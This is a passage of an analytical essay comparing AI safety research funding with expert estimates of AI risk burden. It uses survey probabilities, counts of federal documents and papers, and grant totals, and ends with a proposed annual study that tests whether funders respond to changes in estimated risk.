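Several published lists could replace the invented risks. The 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no new precautions:

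| Risk | Chance of a catastrophe | US federal documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

The document counts come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the closest existing study to a burden comparison for AI. The study used a language model to sort 684 laws, bills, orders and other federal documents by the same 24 risks. A document covers a risk in detail if it sets out specific measures against that risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

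If we treat the probabilities as burden and the documents as effort, we can calculate a divergence for these five risks. With burden as the first distribution, it is 0.28 for mentions and 0.52 for detailed coverage. Almost all of the 0.52 comes from concentration of power, which only one document covers in detail. Without that risk, the divergence for detailed coverage falls to 0.01, a nearly perfect match. Whether federal attention looks badly misdirected or well aimed therefore depends on whether the list includes concentration of power.

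This only demonstrates the method, because counting documents doesn't measure spending. Many of the documents are proposals that never became law, and one document can cover several risks. Hung and colleagues themselves compared the documents with experts' ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad type of risk mention finance. Hung and colleagues warn against treating such gaps as proof of neglect, because their database leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and finance has many of those. A count of AI safety grants would similarly miss general research on computer security or pandemics.

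The probabilities are an even weaker substitute for burden. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the death threshold. Catastrophe is also the top level of the scale and has no upper limit, so a risk with a 5 percent chance of killing a million people would score higher than one with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, even though the second has more than 1,600 times the expected burden.

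The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two risks in the table, so adding the two would count some deaths twice. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the size of the overlap is unknown. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for systems that people cannot understand. Experts who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

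The ranking of risks also depends on the question asked. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth by average severity. A researcher who used the answers as burden shares would give overreliance a larger share based on the experts' picks than based on average severity.

### Matching grants to risks

Shares of research funding are harder to find than lists of risks. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, sorts $680 million of grants by research direction. Field-building, which includes fellowships and new institutes, received $326 million, or 48 percent. Evaluations received about $97 million. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, received about $1 million.

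These directions describe methods rather than dangers, so someone would have to decide how much of each grant belongs to each risk. Interpretability, for example, might help reveal a deceptive AI system, a biased one or one that leaks private data. The sorting is also coarse, because about two thirds of the evaluation money consists of the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, which do more than evaluate models.

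Counting papers gives very different results from counting grant money. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability makes up 34.9 percent of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, compared with 0.15 percent of the grant money. One likely reason is that companies and universities pay for much of this work from their own budgets, which the grant data don't include. Research on deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks and controlling AI systems together makes up only 1.3 percent of the papers. Some of that work may appear in company or government reports instead, so paper counts alone could make these subjects look more neglected than they are.

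*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is better suited to a burden comparison because it sorts papers by the harm they address and the setting in which it occurs. It counts 217 academic papers (about 6 percent of the academic total) and 67 corporate papers (about 4 percent of the corporate total) on high-risk uses of AI after release, such as in medicine and finance. Only 22 papers covered AI's influence on human behaviour, and none covered addiction to chatbots. But this list covers harms from products already in use, so it would give no share to extinction.

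Researchers could use a language model to match AI safety grants to the 24 risks, as Schmallenbach and colleagues did with medical papers and diseases. People who know the field would first have to sort a sample by hand. One grant could match several risks. The results would be less reliable than in medicine, because grant descriptions often don't name the risk the work is meant to reduce.

A list of shares also needs to be weighted by tractability. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each catastrophe would be if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and the one for competition between developers fell from 16.6 to 7 percent. These drops may partly reflect tractability, but the experts were not told what the precautions were or what they would cost. A risk with a higher initial estimate can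 also fall by more percentage points.

The *Expert Survey* on reliability and security research asks about tractability directly. It scores each research area's promise by multiplying its ratings for importance and tractability, each out of five. Eight areas rated highly important did not seem tractable with $10 million over two years. The scores can help a funder rank projects, but like the severity ratings of AI incidents, they only give an order, so they cannot serve as *k* in a formula.

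### A study that could settle more

The examples so far show how much depends on choices that a researcher could make after seeing the results. Parity with one disease or another moves the recommended budget from $0.3 billion to $97 billion, and dropping one risk turns a large mismatch into almost none. A useful study would have to fix those choices in advance and then collect the same data every year. It could work as follows:

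1. Before collecting data, the researchers publish their list of risks, a rule for overlaps, three definitions of safety research (narrow, middle and broad) and the yardstick they will use. They also state what result would count as underfunding.
2. They ask a panel of AI experts and a panel of forecasters for the chance that each risk kills more than 1 million people, more than 100 million, or everyone. Separate death tolls make it possible to calculate expected DALYs. The panels also estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe, and the researchers scale the separate risks so that together they do not exceed it.
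3. The panels estimate how much of each risk would disappear if research on it doubled.
4. Funders supply their grants, and companies supply project costs that an outside auditor has checked. Two people assign a sample of the projects to risks without seeing each other's answers, and a language model assigns the rest.
5. The researchers calculate the break-even probability and the divergence under every definition, and publish all of the results.

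The study should report ranges, because a single figure would hide the disagreement among experts. For disease burden, Schmallenbach and colleagues drew many values from within the published margins of error and recalculated the divergence each time. The same procedure would work for AI, but the margins would be much wider.

The middle half of AI experts in the tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. Spreading that risk evenly over the years and pricing it at NIH's American rate gives a budget of $150 million to $7.2 billion a year. If the researchers had promised to call AI safety underfunded only if spending fell below this whole range, then with spending at $1.8 billion they would have to report that the test was inconclusive. That would be disappointing, but more honest than choosing the median and announcing a shortfall or a surplus.

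The most informative part would come after a few years, when the researchers could test whether budgets respond to changes in the estimates. Ballreich and colleagues found almost no such response at NIH. For AI, the test would be

change in ln(funding) = t + c × (earlier change in ln(burden))

Here *t* stands for changes that affect every AI risk in the same year, such as a rise in donors' wealth. If *c* is close to 1, a risk whose estimated burden doubles tends to get twice as much money relative to the others, while a value close to 0 means that funders do not react to changes in burden. The researchers should try delays of one, two and three years, because a foundation can change its grants faster than a government can pass a budget.

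With 24 risks, a single round of changes would reliably reveal only correlations of about 0.54 or more. Five annual surveys would give four rounds of changes and 96 observations, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.28 if the observations were independent. They would not be fully independent, because the same news can raise several estimates at once, so the smallest detectable correlation would be somewhat higher.

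Funding can also change experts' risk estimates. A grant might pay for an experiment that reveals a new danger, and experts would then raise their estimates. Successful research would lower them, which would make funding appear to follow a falling risk. Measuring the change in burden over a period before funding changes reduces this problem but does not remove it. Excluding panel members whose work depends on the grants would help, as would examining years in which an outside event suddenly changed the estimate for one risk.

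This test measures only whether funders act on the best estimates they have, so it works even if the experts are wrong about the probability of a catastrophe. A response near zero would suggest that AI safety funders have become as set in their habits as NIH.
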